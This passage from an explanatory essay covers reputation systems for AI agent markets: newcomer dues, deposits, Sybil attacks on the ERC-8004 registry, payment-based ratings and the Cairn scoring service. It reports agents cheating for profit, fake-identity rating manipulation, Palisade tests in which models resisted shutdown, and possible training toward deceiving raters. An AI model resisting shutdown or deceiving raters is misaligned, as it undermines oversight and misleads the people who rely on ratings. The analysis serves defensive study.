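If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players must exploit newcomers about 58.5% of the time. An honest newcomer's first-round payoff is then slightly negative instead of 1. Players recover part of this later by exploiting other newcomers, but the average lifetime payoff still falls from 10 to about 9.5.

The loss grows with turnover, from 5% in this example to 11% if a fifth of the players leave each round. If more than about 38% leave each round, one round of dues cannot deter cheating, even if established players exploit every newcomer. Markets full of agents that exist for only a few transactions could have this problem.

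Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes. For example, distrusting newcomers only when somebody has recently cheated would help little, because in a large population somebody nearly always has, at least by accident.

One remedy is to charge an entry fee for each name, but a fee high enough to deter rich players may exclude poor ones. Friedman and Resnick prefer to have an intermediary issue each person only one special name per community, using encryption so that the intermediary does not learn which name belongs to whom. Players can still use ordinary names, but others will distrust them. This system restores full cooperation without revealing who anyone is. In a market of agents, the intermediary would have to issue these names to people or firms, because a program could otherwise request one for every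 copy of itself.

### When a good record becomes worth cashing in

An agent with a good record has more to lose by cheating, but customers also entrust it with more money that it could steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this trade-off. In its main numerical example, an agent can earn a fee of 6 cents on each dollar entrusted to it, or it can cheat, keep 70 cents of each dollar and start again with almost no reputation.

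Suppose reputations change very slowly and the agent values each round's earnings at γ times those of the round before. For each dollar of regular business, honest work is then worth a total of 6/(1 − γ) cents. If γ is 0.95, that is 120 cents, more than the 70 the agent could steal, so it stays honest. If γ is 0.9, the total is 60 cents, and an agent with a lot of business cheats. One with little business still stays honest, because the theft would not cover the cost of starting again.

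A deposit can change this. If the agent forfeits 20 cents per dollar when it cheats, the theft brings in only 50 cents, and honesty is again more profitable. Deposits also tie up honest agents' money, which makes honest work less profitable. But in the slow-changing case, a larger deposit never makes an honest agent start cheating, as long as honest work remains profitable.

Gatta and colleagues also find that cheating is generally more attractive when an agent can keep its old name with a lower rating than when it has to start again from nothing. Expelling cheats therefore deters cheating more than lowering their ratings does, as long as new names attract little business. These results come from a model, so they do not show how large a deposit real agents would need.

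### False identities in a public registry

When new names are easy to create, one party can also pose as many, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. The false identities can praise each other or criticise a competitor. Because anyone can create a false majority this way, honest comments no longer offer the protection that Sommerfeld and colleagues hoped for.

The largest test so far is ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of AI agents on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its owner or authorised operators can rate it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all registrations and ratings on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 until 13 May:

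| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as probably coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
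| Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 out of 100 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Most of the 173,473 registrations were placeholders. The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts first received money from the same source. Unrelated people can get their first funds from the same place, so this doesn't prove coordination. But the largest groups of these reviewers also gave many agents the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

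At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a completed task. The scores were also not comparable, because reviewers used the same field for stars, percentages and dollars of revenue. On Base, the median agent had received about 70 cents in payments, 259 times the cost of manipulating its score.

Each identity is also a token that its owner can transfer, so a good record can pass to somebody who did nothing to earn it. The standard includes a third registry for independent checks of agents' work. These checks might be harder to fake, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version of the registry on these blockchains. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) also describes the registry as not yet meaningfully used.

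Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry require proof of a transaction, use medians instead of averages and limit each person's influence rather than each account's. Limiting influence by person again requires a way to tell who is behind an account.

### Ratings based on payments

Another approach is to look at where buyers spend their money rather than at what reviewers write. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) analysed 66 million payments by software agents, worth $6.1 million. Half of the payments were for a cent or less. The researchers work at Circle, which issues the digital currency used for most of these payments.

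Suppose Anna's agent regularly pays a weather service and wants a map service. Anduin looks for other buyers who pay the same weather service and checks which map services they pay. A dishonest map service can create any number of fake customers, but they count only if they spend real money at a business that Anna's agent already uses.

In tests with 813 buyers, Anduin's top recommendation was the provider the buyer chose next in 23.6% of cases, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers. Manipulating the ratings cost about 20% of what those buyers had spent in total, compared with 0.9% for a standard method that counts similar customers.

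That is a large improvement, but it offers little protection if a buyer who has spent a few dollars then trusts a stranger with a thousand. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a reputation score alone does not limit a buyer's loss, and proposes payment limits that extra false identities cannot raise. Payments also do not show whether buyers were satisfied with the service they chose. A new provider that shares no customers with Anna's other suppliers gets no rating, so honest newcomers are again at a disadvantage.

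### Cairn, a shared rating service

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service where agents can look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards. Cairn first standardises names so that ratings of the same service under slightly different web addresses count together. Raters give a score s from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless) and a weight w, which is 1 if they used the service and 0.5 if they only inspected it.

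For each service, Cairn in effect keeps a total of good evidence, G, and bad evidence, B, both starting at zero. A rating adds w × s to G and w × (1 − s) to B. Both totals halve every three days, so after t days without new ratings, each is 2^(−t/3) times what it was. Cairn's confidence in the record is

h = (G + B)/(G + B + 3),

and the overall score is

h × (G + 1)/(G + B + 2) + (1 − h) × ½.

An unrated service therefore scores 0.5 with a confidence of zero. One worst-possible rating lowers the score only to 0.458, so a single liar can do little damage. Larger numbers of ratings have more effect, but it fades quickly:

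| Ratings received at once | Score that day | After 3 days | After 12 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten perfect ratings | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Ten worst-possible ratings | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

The fading lets Cairn keep up with services that improve or break down. But it also makes a cheat that stays away for two weeks look almost like a newcomer, even if it keeps the same name.

Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations, each repeated 100 times. Some agents gave wrong answers, some gave everyone else the worst rating, and some formed groups whose members praised each other and criticised outsiders. Others behaved well at first and then turned bad. Cairn detected 95% of this last type within the simulated period, and the rest when the researchers ran the simulations for longer.

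Slander and collusion did little harm while dishonest raters were a minority. As dishonest raters approached half of the population, the system broke down suddenly, and in the slander test nearly all honest agents ended up with bad reputations. The researchers set the number of dishonest agents in advance, so the simulations do not show how easily one party could create a dishonest majority. Raters need an access key, but Chard and colleagues acknowledge that false identities remain a fundamental threat.

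Refusing to deal with suspects also unexpectedly made Cairn worse at identifying liars. On a scale where 1 means no missed liars and no false accusations, Cairn scored 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured partners with better scores. When they dealt only with partners above a fixed score, it fell to 0.07, because agents stopped using the suspects and so produced no new evidence against them. A community of strict discriminators might therefore need a few members who keep testing agents with bad records.

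Warnings were also harder to find than praise. When an agent described a task, Cairn's search put the relevant service in its top five results 34% of the time if the service's record was mostly bad, and 72% of the time otherwise.

In a field test, a language model rated three comments by each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Its ratings barely correlated with the upvotes the agents had received (0.03) but correlated strongly with a second model's ratings (0.85). Popularity was evidently a poor guide to quality as the models judged it, though two models can share the same mistakes.

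### Who has a reason to avoid a bad record

All these systems assume that a bad record gives somebody a reason to behave better. Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that this could require. "Thin" identity connects a machine's acts to a responsible human. "Thick" identity picks out the machine itself, as a lasting unit with consistent goals.

Deterring owners requires only thin identity. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes letting agents enter a market only if they have a permanent identifier tied to their owner's verified legal identity and a deposit that they forfeit for malicious or negligent acts. The owner would then have a reason to choose a reliable model and supervise it. This deters the owner only if they have something to lose and could have prevented the harm. Arbel and colleagues argue that owners often won't be able to prevent harm, because they cannot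 foresee or check every decision an agent makes.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Its agents have identities independent of any human operator and earn trust through their own records. A bad record would then have to deter the machine itself, which can happen only if the machine takes later consequences into account and the penalty interferes with something it is trying to achieve.

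Some machines seem to meet the first condition. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, selfish language-model agents helped far more when gossip could affect their later earnings, though they had been instructed to care about those earnings. An agent that exists for a single sale lacks this reason to help.

The second condition depends on which unit has the goals. Arbel and colleagues compare the problem to a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty, in which Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either succeeds, deterring them requires punishing both. Copies of an agent could resemble the twins in either case. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which some models resisted shutdown more when they read that no other copy existed. This suggests that these models don't treat the end of one copy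 as the end of everything they are pursuing, but it is only indirect evidence of how they would respond to a bad record.

Arbel and colleagues avoid having to settle this by proposing a new kind of company, the "A-corp". Humans would publicly register as its owners, and AI agents would run it. It could own money and computing power, sign contracts and be sued. A digital certificate would show which acts were the company's, and the record would belong to the company however often its agents changed. Agents that need its resources would have a reason to obey the law and keep out agents with other goals, and badly run companies would go bankrupt.

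Nobody has tested this, and Gatta and colleagues' calculation would still apply. Agents could loot a company if the theft were worth more to them than the company's future business. This approach would also require new law. O'Keefe points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (2025) that the law currently imposes duties on persons, so it is unclear how an AI agent could break it.

Bad records could also change how machines behave through their developers, even if the machines themselves are not deterred. If operators abandon models with poor ratings, developers lose sales and have a reason to train the next version differently. This requires ratings that identify the model version, and enough operators using each version to distinguish the model's faults from the operators' own. Developers would also have a reason to train for any behaviour that earns good ratings, which could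 include deceiving the people and machines that give them.
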